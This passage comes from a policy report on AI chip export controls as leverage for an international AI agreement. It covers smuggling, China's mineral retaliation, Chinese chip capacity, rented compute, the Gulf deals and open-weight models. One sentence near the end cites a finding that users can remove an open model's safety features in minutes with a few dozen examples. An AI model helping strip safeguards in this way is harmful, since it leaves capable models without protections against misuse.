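South Korea has factories in China at stake as well as sales. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a large share of its ordinary memory chips in Wuxi. These factories need American equipment, and Washington at first exempted them from its rules. It withdrew the standing exemptions at the end of 2025 and replaced them with yearly approvals. In December 2024 it also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and applied the ban to Korean companies because they use American technology. South Korean companies therefore comply largely because Washington can hurt them, and Seoul has adopted much less of the policy as its own.

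This kind of pressure solves the problem of the two sellers in the earlier example, because a company that undercuts the others loses its American supplies. But allies who follow mainly because of pressure will probably stop when it weakens. They also watch what Washington lets its own firms sell. A Dutch minister who has blocked ASML's sales will find that harder to defend at home while Nvidia is selling China $2.4 billion of chips in a quarter.

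### Smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. The range for 2024 is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and both estimates are now old.

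Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a third country, such as Malaysia, and send them on. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, but quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened in data centers outside China.

Smuggling a chip weakens the penalty, but the chipmaker still gets paid by the company that ordered the server. Chipmakers therefore have little financial reason to look closely at a suspicious customer unless fines are heavy. Location checks like those the Chip Security Act would require could help, but they may put off legal buyers. After American lawmakers proposed such features, China's government publicly questioned whether Nvidia's H20 chip had hidden vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denies, and customers became more reluctant to buy it.

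### Making the threat credible

**Domestic law.** A chip restriction set by law stays in force until the legislature changes it, whereas an agency can cancel its own rule in a day. But a law can outlast its purpose. In 1974 Congress denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, including the Soviet Union. Russia was letting people leave freely by the early 1990s, but Congress did not stop applying the law to Russia until 2012. A non-member that remembers this may doubt that joining an AI agreement would get it chips. The law should therefore say exactly what ends the ban, such as a certificate from the agreement's inspectors. The 18-month minimum in the OVERWATCH Act has no such condition, so China can't shorten it by changing its behavior and might wait instead.

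Trager and colleagues' strong version would expel a member that sells to outsiders. In the example with two sellers, the loss from expulsion would have to exceed 2 to keep a member from selling while the other refuses (10 − 2 = 8), and exceed 5 to keep it from selling if the other has already started. The loss could easily be that large for a country whose chip industry needs parts from several other members. That is doubtful for the United States, since the others would lose American chips, models and cloud services by expelling it.

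The other members could compensate the United States for its lost chip sales. If half the chips have no other buyer and denial raises the chance of China joining by 10 percentage points, the United States expects to gain $2 billion and lose $7.1 billion, while the other members expect to gain $8 billion. A $6 billion payment to the United States would therefore leave everyone better off. But voters would hate to see their taxes go to Nvidia, which made a profit of $120 billion in its 2026 financial year, and any company would exaggerate its lost sales. Members might do better to buy the unsold chips and put them in computing centers that all members can use, which would compensate the chipmaker and make membership more attractive.

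Members could also pass a restriction into law during a chip shortage, when it costs their companies least because other buyers will take the chips. Congress has roughly this opportunity in December 2026. But the law would still have to survive the first year of weak demand, when chipmakers will ask for its repeal and an outsider with cash will offer to buy their unsold stock.

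## Retaliation: China's controls on critical minerals

China can retaliate against countries that restrict its access to chips by refusing to sell them minerals they need for electronics, magnets and weapons. In 2025 this threat probably won it several American concessions, including permission for Nvidia to sell it the H20 chip again, but Washington kept its restrictions on the best AI chips. Members of an AI agreement that withheld chips from China would face the same threat, and China could choose which of them to hurt most.

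### Why a few minerals matter

China produces 99 percent of the world's new gallium, according to Schnebele's *Gallium*, a 2026 summary for the US Geological Survey. Producers mostly recover gallium while processing aluminum ore. Gallium compounds go into lasers, telecommunications equipment and some chips for high-performance computers, and they have no effective substitute in many military uses. Germanium, which also comes mainly from China, goes into fiber-optic cables and infrared lenses.

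Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The rare earths dysprosium and terbium keep magnets strong at high temperatures, so manufacturers use them in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Chipmakers use some rare earths to put thin coatings on silicon wafers. The processors that train AI models are mostly silicon, so a rare-earth shortage would affect them mainly through the machines that make them and the equipment around them.

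These minerals cost little compared with the products made from them. The United States imported about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025, less than a thousandth of Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers in its 2026 financial year. China therefore loses far less revenue by refusing to sell gallium than the United States loses by withholding chips. Yet *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), a USGS modelling study, estimates that a complete Chinese export ban on gallium and germanium would shrink the US economy by about $3.4 billion.

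### Four rounds of controls

| Date | What came before | What China did | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chip-making equipment | Required export licenses for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Wider American restrictions on chip technology | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and sales of any dual-use goods to its military | General ban suspended until January 27, 2027; military ban in force |
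| April 2025 | Trump's worldwide tariffs | Required licenses for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | An American rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Added five rare earths and claimed control over some goods made abroad | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Observers widely saw China's December 2024 ban on critical mineral exports as retaliation for the Biden administration's chip restrictions, according to *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America report published by Alaska Native News. The April 2025 controls followed tariffs unrelated to AI. China might therefore restrict mineral exports less readily in response to an AI agreement than it did in a general trade war, or it might see the agreement as part of the same conflict.

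The October 2025 controls were the most ambitious. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get permission from China's commerce ministry before exporting certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. A Japanese factory would have needed a Chinese license to sell a $2,000 motor to an American customer if the motor contained $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium.

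The ministry would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for research on AI with possible military uses. It would have refused most applications for military use. The United States has long claimed similar control over foreign chips made with American technology. China would have struggled to trace all the dysprosium, but large manufacturers that rely on Chinese suppliers would have had good reason to comply.

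The rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1, 2025, but China suspended them on November 7, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The United States was therefore bargaining over a threat that China had not yet carried out.

### The 2025 truce and its renewals

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls, make it easier for American companies and their suppliers to get licenses for the minerals, drop its retaliatory tariffs, buy American soybeans, and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

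The United States cut its fentanyl-related tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. It also suspended for a year its measures against China's shipping industry and the affiliates rule, which would have extended American export restrictions from blacklisted companies to the companies they own.

The White House was too optimistic when it said the new licenses meant the "de facto removal" of all the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. Global Rift reports that exporters of the seven rare earths China controlled in April 2025 still need a license for each case.

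The suspensions began to expire in November 2026. On November 9, China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

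A week later, the US Commerce Department restricted the overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. This strained what *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) calls an unwritten bargain: Washington holds off on new technology restrictions, and China keeps exporting critical minerals. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026).

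China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on November 27. Instead, on November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it extended the suspension by two months.

The truce remains fragile. On November 25 the United States proposed a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China reserved the right to respond. But the proposal exempts goods covered by a $30 billion tariff-cutting arrangement that the two governments made in September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

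China may have held back because threatening to retaliate gives it more leverage than retaliating would. It can also retaliate without announcing it by delaying export licenses, since an American buyer can't easily tell whether a late license is a punishment or just slow paperwork. Stan reports American complaints that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

### What the controls did to prices and factories

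The controls' effect is clearest for germanium. According to USGS, China's exports in the first nine months of the year fell from 36,656 kilograms in 2023 to 18,787 in 2024 and 7,520 in 2025, a drop of about 80 percent in two years. Some buyers may have stocked up before licensing began in August 2023, which would exaggerate the fall. USGS also reports that the price in Europe rose from $1,550 a kilogram in January 2024 to $5,380 in October 2025.

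The ban on gallium sales to the United States did much less damage. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 kilograms to 25,000, even though the ban lasted until November. The average price rose by about 30 percent, which added roughly $3.5 million to the cost of that year's imports. Since China makes nearly all the world's new gallium, much of this metal probably came from China through third countries. But American companies imported about a quarter less gallium as wafers, the thin disks used to make chips.

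The rare-earth licensing requirement of April 2025 covered exports to every country, so buyers couldn't avoid it by ordering through another country. In May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. Exports recovered over the summer as China issued more licenses.

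China therefore must choose between a narrow ban, which buyers can evade through other countries, and a broad one, which works but angers countries it has no quarrel with. A group of states withholding chips faces the same choice, since a chip sold to Malaysia can end up in China.

### Did the minerals cause the American concessions?

| American concession | Evidence that minerals mattered | Other explanations |
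|---|---|---|
| Let companies sell China chip-design software again, July 2025 | Washington had stopped the sales in May, during a dispute over slow mineral licenses, and resumed them after China promised to speed up | It may have stopped them mainly to have something to trade |
| Allowed H20 sales, July 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip was part of the deal on magnets | Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales |
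| Suspended the affiliates rule, November 2025 | China announced its October controls nine days after Washington published the rule, and the two suspensions have run almost in parallel | China also offered soybean purchases and tariff cuts |
| Cut tariffs by 10 percentage points, November 2025 | Very little | The White House links the cut to fentanyl |

The evidence that China's mineral controls won US concessions is strongest for the affiliates rule, because each government suspended the measure that the other most wanted to stop. The H20 case is less clear. Lutnick's remark suggests that minerals helped, but the administration may have wanted to sell the chip anyway and used the magnet deal to justify the sale to critics.

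Tariffs also put pressure on China. In October 2025 Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, which may explain why China suspended its new controls within a month. The US Supreme Court struck down most of the administration's tariffs in February 2026 (Ma, 2026, *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries' leaders*). China did not restore its mineral controls after the ruling, which suggests that those tariffs were not the only thing restraining China, although it knew that Washington could impose new ones under other laws.

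Some important American restrictions survived. The Busan deal did not give China access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and in November 2026 Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centers despite the risk to its mineral supplies. China's mineral controls seem to have been most effective at reversing measures that were new or mattered little to the administration. This should worry members of an AI agreement, since a new penalty is easiest to bargain away in its first few months.

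### How retaliation can split the members

Suppose three members each face the figures from the first section's example, in which a penalty is worth 30 to the members and costs them 15 in lost sales and 10 in retaliation. Each gains 5 by keeping the penalty, and China's retaliation costs them 30 in total. China could break up the group without doing more total damage by aiming all of its retaliation at one member. That member's costs would rise to 45, more than the 30 the penalty is worth, and it would drop the penalty.

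Countries differ in how much they need each mineral. The large car industries in Germany and Japan use a lot of rare-earth magnets. The Netherlands needs fewer magnets, but a shortage that delayed ASML's machines would affect every chipmaker. China could put pressure on a member with a suffering car industry and no leading AI developer to protect.

In February 2026, China put 20 Japanese organizations, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list for dual-use exports and placed others under export controls. It blamed Japan's "remilitarization", according to headlines accompanying Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Although the dispute was not about chips, it showed that China could restrict exports to one American ally while keeping its truce with Washington.

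The Busan deal could also have divided the allies. China's suspension of the October controls helped every country, but the licenses Washington negotiated were for American users and their suppliers. A Dutch or Korean company outside those supply chains had no such promise. Members of an AI agreement could reduce this risk by promising not to make separate deals on minerals, although the United States would find that promise hard to keep if its factories were closing.

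### Stockpiles

The cheapest defense is to stockpile minerals before a dispute. American companies held 3,400 kilograms of gallium at the end of 2025, about nine weeks of use. At that year's average price, a full year's supply would cost $11 million, and a year's imports of gallium arsenide wafers another $120 million. A government that bought so much at once would push the price up, and it would have to store the right grades of gallium and types of wafer. Even so, the cost would be far less than the billions of dollars that chipmakers could lose by refusing to sell to China.

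Magnets are harder to stockpile because manufacturers need many shapes and grades. The US government's possible purchases for fiscal year 2025 included 450 tons of magnet block and 300 tons of an oxide used to make magnets, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a much larger reserve, Project Vault, with about $12 billion in funding, most of it a loan from the government's export bank. But a stockpile only delays a shortage, and China can estimate how long it will last.

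### New mines and refineries

A new supplier has to survive Chinese competition as well as build a plant. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing new gallium between 2013 and 2016. Together with South Korea and Ukraine, they still have equipment that could produce about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what the United States uses. But Chinese plants can produce 700,000 kilograms more than they do now. If other countries reopened their plants, China could flood the market and make those plants unprofitable again.

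Governments can protect a new producer by guaranteeing a price. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only working rare-earth mine in the United States. It also promised the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years. If the market price is $70, the Pentagon owes $40 a kilogram, or $40 million for every 1,000 tons. The company plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028, which would bring its total capacity to about 10,000 tons a year. The 450 tons of magnet block that the government considered buying would equal less than three weeks' output at that rate.

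American spending on gallium is much smaller. Schnebele lists up to $6 million for research and a $29.9 million award for a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Companies have announced other projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

China has also tried to slow these projects. On June 22, 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon added many Chinese firms to its list of military-linked companies, China banned exports of dual-use goods to MP Materials, USA Rare Earth and eight other American companies. It also barred anyone in other countries from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to the ten companies. *China Hits Back*, an article by the Chinese market data firm Shanghai Metals Market, argues that losing Chinese chemicals and technical help will raise MP Materials' costs and could delay USA Rare Earth's magnet factory in Oklahoma, which is due to open in 2028. The article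 openly takes Beijing's side, but both companies do need skills that are scarce outside China.

Federal spending has not yet reduced overall American dependence on imported minerals. The United States relied on imports for more than half of its use of 54 minerals in 2025, up from 46 the year before, despite more than $1 billion in federal investment, according to The Deep Dive's *US Grew More Reliant on Mineral Imports in 2025, Reversing Two-Year Decline* (2026). That count includes imports from friendly countries and barely reflects mines still under construction.

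Japan's experience gives a better idea of how long it takes to reduce dependence on China. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and looked for other suppliers. Its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but this took more than a decade.

### Support among members

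Members can also share the damage. In the example with three members, China's retaliation leaves the member it targets 15 worse off than if that member had dropped the penalty, while the other two are each 15 better off. If each of those two gives the target 8, all three gain by keeping the penalty. The two could give money or minerals from their own stockpiles.

Oil-importing countries made a similar arrangement after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports and agree to share supplies in a serious shortage. The United States signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand in October 2025, but the White House's summary doesn't include a duty to share supplies.

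Sharing would be easier for gallium than for magnets, because members could store a year's supply of gallium cheaply. But sharing would also require members to ignore Chinese bans on resale. A German company that sent Chinese dysprosium to a blacklisted American company could lose its own supply. Members would therefore need to build up stocks from other sources, such as Lynas, or agree in advance to compensate companies that China cuts off for helping.

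Some of these defenses would be ready sooner than others. Members could probably buy enough gallium within months, but two of the main new American magnet factories are not due to open until 2028. If an AI agreement began withholding chips from China in 2027, its members would have to rely mostly on stockpiles and each other's help for at least the first year.

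## Do states cut off from chips join, or turn elsewhere?

China has responded to American chip restrictions by building its own supply, which is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Countries that can't make advanced chips have mostly kept buying American ones and accepted some of Washington's conditions. But those conditions concerned smuggling, Chinese equipment and investment, so the countries' acceptance of them is weak evidence that they would accept AI safety rules in return for chips.

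### What China can make

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, with the best doing about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei's output for the year would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power and Nvidia's about 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

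Even this overstates what China can do alone. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before Washington banned its sale to China in December 2024. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that the press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave them time to prepare. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind of memory, which makes them suitable mainly for reading a user's prompt, not for writing the answer.

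Chinese memory makers had announced plans to ship a more advanced generation of memory by 2026, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). But in November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that none of them was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei's competitors face the same shortage. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it must compete with Huawei for production at SMIC, China's most advanced chip factory. Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admits that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

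Chinese chips may still take most of the Chinese market. One forecast puts their share at half in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect it to reach 90 percent. These percentages are a poor measure of how many chips China has, because if Washington and Beijing keep Nvidia out, the domestic share will approach 100 percent however few chips Chinese companies make.

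### How much of the loss China can replace

These figures allow a rough estimate of s, the share of the loss from a penalty that an outsider can avoid. China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the restrictions, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire). If Chinese companies would buy a fifth of Nvidia's computing power without the restrictions, their purchases in 2026 would equal 4.6 million H100s. Huawei's chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, replace 19 percent of that. Other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and rented chips push s above 19 percent.

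Epoch AI also works out an optimistic case for 2030, in which China greatly expands its memory production and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. How much that would replace depends on Nvidia:

| Nvidia's output in 2030 | A fifth of it | Share that Huawei replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2028 (about 100 million H100s) | 20 million | 60–90% |
| Grows as fast as from 2026 to 2028 (about 435 million) | 87 million | 14–21% |

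So even if Huawei increased its output more than tenfold, China could still be about as short of chips as it is now, relative to what it could have bought. If progress at Nvidia and TSMC stalls, denying China chips will lose most of its force.

China's absolute computing power also matters for an AI agreement. The MIRI group's draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. With 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 chip output, running at a quarter of maximum speed, China could finish a run of that size in under three days. The chips might do worse in practice. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, it couldn't complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. Still, denying China chips is very unlikely to keep it below such a low limit unless it agrees to the limit.

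China's leaders also seem to want American chips less than we would expect from these numbers. In December 2025, McGuire thought Beijing was refusing Nvidia's H20 chips to get permission to buy better ones. Washington then licensed the H200, which has six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing kept most of those out too. It may be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The simpler explanation is that it would accept a few years of scarcity to avoid depending on the United States. If so, offering chips is a poor way to recruit it.

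### Did denial speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics say the chip restrictions on China pushed it to build its own chip industry. Supporters reply that China was already trying to do so, and that the restrictions held it back. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has published both arguments.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the export controls got Chinese companies to start buying Chinese chips and chip-making machines, which officials had struggled to achieve for decades. The companies had preferred better foreign products, but they began to switch once they feared losing their foreign suppliers. Chinese makers of chip-making machines had 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025.

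*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, an earlier CSIS paper, presents the other side. China adopted self-sufficiency in chips as a goal in 2006, and in 2015 it set detailed targets, including a Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machine by 2030. Its toolmakers' research spending was growing very fast before the restrictions, and that growth slowed a little after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells, where Washington restricted nothing. In chips, its progress depended more on how hard each technology was than on how tightly Washington controlled it. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Washington mostly restricted the hardest technologies.

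The jump in Chinese toolmakers' market share may exaggerate their progress. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled foreign machines while they could, and ASML's chief executive predicted in 2024 that these purchases would soon fall. Suppose chipmakers buy $36 billion of foreign machines and $12 billion of Chinese ones in one year, then cut their foreign purchases to $22 billion the next. The Chinese share rises from 25 to 35 percent even though Chinese toolmakers' sales haven't grown.

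There is better evidence that denial made China try harder to do without American technology. In April 2018, Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips, which Chinese leaders treated as a turning point. The following year, the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full-time, even though YMTC did not yet face significant American restrictions.

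YMTC's reaction is a problem for any group that wants to recruit with threats, because any notice that gives outsiders time to join also gives them time to find substitutes.

China has tried harder to make the best AI chips but still cannot. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects this gap to last through 2030. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built such a machine from parts of old ASML ones, but a working prototype can be many years from mass production. The restrictions have therefore probably sped up China's production of older chips and the machines for making them, but delayed its production of the most advanced AI chips.

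Nobody knows how long the delay will last. Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes the restrictions, observes that the debate has moved from whether the restrictions can contain China to how long they can hold it back. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* casts doubt on whether the gap will persist, since past export controls rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. The delay helps recruit China only if members offer it a deal before the delay ends.

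### Chinese models and rented chips

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably larger.

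Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by training more efficiently and by using foreign chips, including chips they rent abroad. The US Commerce Department's export control agency says its November rule on overseas data centers is meant to stop them from getting around the restrictions by renting (BIS 2026).

A US interim final rule requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, to get a license if they know the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

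The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 H100s in one data center or a group of linked ones. That is far too few to train a leading model quickly, but even at a quarter of their maximum speed, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month. Chinese companies could also rent smaller numbers of chips in many unconnected data centers, enough to run models for customers.

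The rule will help show how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot might exaggerate the harm to win help from its government. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind American ones in late 2027, rented chips mattered less than Washington believed.

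### The AI Diffusion rule

Most countries have no prospect of making their own advanced chips, so they have to choose a supplier. The Biden administration tried to use this dependence in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion rule, which set limits on chip sales to nearly every country.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close partners, such as Britain and Japan | Almost unrestricted |
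| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel and Poland | Up to 50,000 H100s or their equivalent per country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 with an agreement with Washington |
| Bottom | China, Russia and others under an arms embargo | Effectively none |

Data center companies could exceed the caps in the middle group if they met strict security standards, reported regularly on their chips, and submitted a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centers and supply chains. The rule thus tied access to keeping chips and models away from China. It did not require governments to test AI models for dangerous abilities or hold any of them back.

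The AI Diffusion Rule had obvious flaws as a way to recruit countries. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) points out that it offered countries in the middle group no path to the top one. The cap was also higher than most of them needed, so the offer to double it gave them little reason to sign an agreement. India was likely to reach the cap quickly, but it was annoyed at being in the middle group, as was Israel. The rule also put European Union members in different groups, although they are supposed to form a single market.

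The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 after industry and American partners protested. The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally repealed most of it, including its controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. Because the caps never took effect, nobody learned whether countries would have signed agreements to raise them.

### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. It began with the Gulf, where it could offer access to chips that Washington had restricted since 2023. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the deals from Trump's visit in May 2025 would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. G42's 100,000 chips a year would equal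 the Diffusion rule's cap for the whole UAE over three years, even if it signed an agreement. Saudi Arabia would start with 18,000 chips.

In return, both countries promised investment. The Saudi chips were part of a $600 billion package. The White House said the UAE would pay for data centers in the US at least as large as those in the UAE, and would bring its national security rules closer to American ones to prevent smuggling. G42 had told the Financial Times in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's decision is good evidence that a country's leading AI company will change suppliers to get American chips.

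The Gulf case isn't evidence about AI safety, because neither country's published promises included safety tests or limits on what its companies could train. Many other terms were undisclosed or perhaps undecided, such as who could use the data centers remotely and what would happen if a Gulf state broke the deal. The US government doesn't seem to have asked the UAE to test its most capable models, though the UAE would probably have agreed. It had no developer close to the lead, so the tests would have cost it much less than the investments it promised.

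When the administration argued that China would sell chips to the Gulf if the United States didn't, China couldn't have done so. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 Nvidia chips Washington planned to sell the UAE in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made that year combined. The United States could have asked for more in return and probably still made the sale.

Washington's bargaining position will weaken as the chips arrive. It can stop future sales, but Just Security warns that a Gulf government that came to see AI as vital could freeze its payments or even seize the chips on its territory. If an AI agreement sold chips to a country like the UAE in return for following safety rules, the sellers would be wise to deliver them in small batches and check compliance before each delivery.

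### Conditions that partners cannot meet

Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, includes countries that the Diffusion rule would have put in its middle tier, such as the UAE. Since Pax Silica sets no AI safety rules, their membership shows only that countries will join an American-led group that requires little of them.

But good relations with Washington don't guarantee access. The rule of November 2026 also introduced license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Malaysia and Thailand had signed minerals agreements with the United States only a year earlier. American companies can still send chips to their own data centers in these countries without a license if the exporter reports the shipment, but shipments to a Malaysian cloud company need one.

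Carnegie predicted in 2025 that restrictions on Southeast Asia would move smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Brazil's place on the list suggests that American officials share this worry. A country can respond by policing its chip buyers better, but the published rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, includes no test for getting off the list. Washington would have more influence if it published one, as the European Union does with its fishing warnings.

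In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and restricted access to AI models by nationality. This was the order, described earlier, that led Anthropic to turn off its two newest models for everyone. According to Lawfare, the order came on June 12 and the models returned on July 1. Citizens of allied countries lost access along with citizens of rival countries, and allied governments could not have prevented this by adopting better safety rules.

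An order like this doesn't recruit anyone, though it can protect a dangerous model from misuse. It also makes later offers less attractive, because access to members' technology, which is part of B in the joining rule, is worth less to a government that expects to lose it without warning. Losing two leading models for nineteen days also gave governments that wanted to rely less on foreign AI a practical reason to spend more on alternatives.

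### China's counter-offer

China offers other countries a place in a new organization, free models and a small number of chips. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its possible headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and promised to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries. The offer appeals to the governments that felt shut out by the Diffusion rule. But China asks them for very little in return, so a large membership would not show that they preferred Chinese safety rules to American ones.

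Chips are the weakest part of China's offer. In May 2025, a Malaysian official announced the first use of Huawei's AI chips outside China, but the plan involved only 3,000 chips, and the government distanced itself from the announcement within days. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so every chip it exports makes the shortage in China worse. If production grows as much as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes, China might export more chips to win over a few important countries, even if that slows its progress at home.

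China's open models have been far more popular. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers in China and the United States use these models at broadly similar rates. Chinese models rarely appear in American patents, though this may be because companies prefer not to mention them.

Jin and colleagues also examined whether American restrictions encouraged this openness. They counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to work on them, around the dates of major American policy announcements. Copying of projects linked to China rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for projects linked to the United States. The difference was largest around the restrictions on chips.

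This association does not prove causation. The restrictions of October 2022 came just before ChatGPT, which set off a worldwide rush to build language models. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Chinese developers had a reason to turn to open models even without the chip restrictions. The Chinese government had also promoted open-source software for years. But the restrictions may well have added to the appeal of models that no foreign government could switch off.

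### How an open-weight model weakens denial

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, but once its developer publishes the weights, others can use the model without training it themselves. Large models still need powerful machines to run. However, Gomes points out that free software now runs compressed versions of smaller models on ordinary computers, where no supplier can cut users off.

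Users can also change the model. Jin and colleagues found that outside developers' best adaptations often matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. But Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that users can also remove safety features in minutes with a few dozen training examples. An outsider can therefore have a capable model with none of the members' safeguards, without breaking any restriction on chips.

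Open-weight models raise s in the joining rule. If a country can do 70 percent of what it wants from AI with downloaded models and the chips it already has, it loses only the other 30 percent when members stop selling to it. In the first section's example, a country in that position stayed out even when the penalty was certain.

Denying chips to outsiders still hurts those that want to do more than download a model. A country needs many chips to serve millions of users, and far more to train a better model than the one it downloaded. It also depends on foreign developers to keep publishing their models. Members could make outsiders less able to rely on downloads by agreeing not to release the weights of their most capable models, but this would work only if China took part, since its companies publish the best downloadable models. Outsiders would keep the models they already had, but these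 would fall further behind with each new generation.

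## Penalizing goods and services made with outsiders' AI

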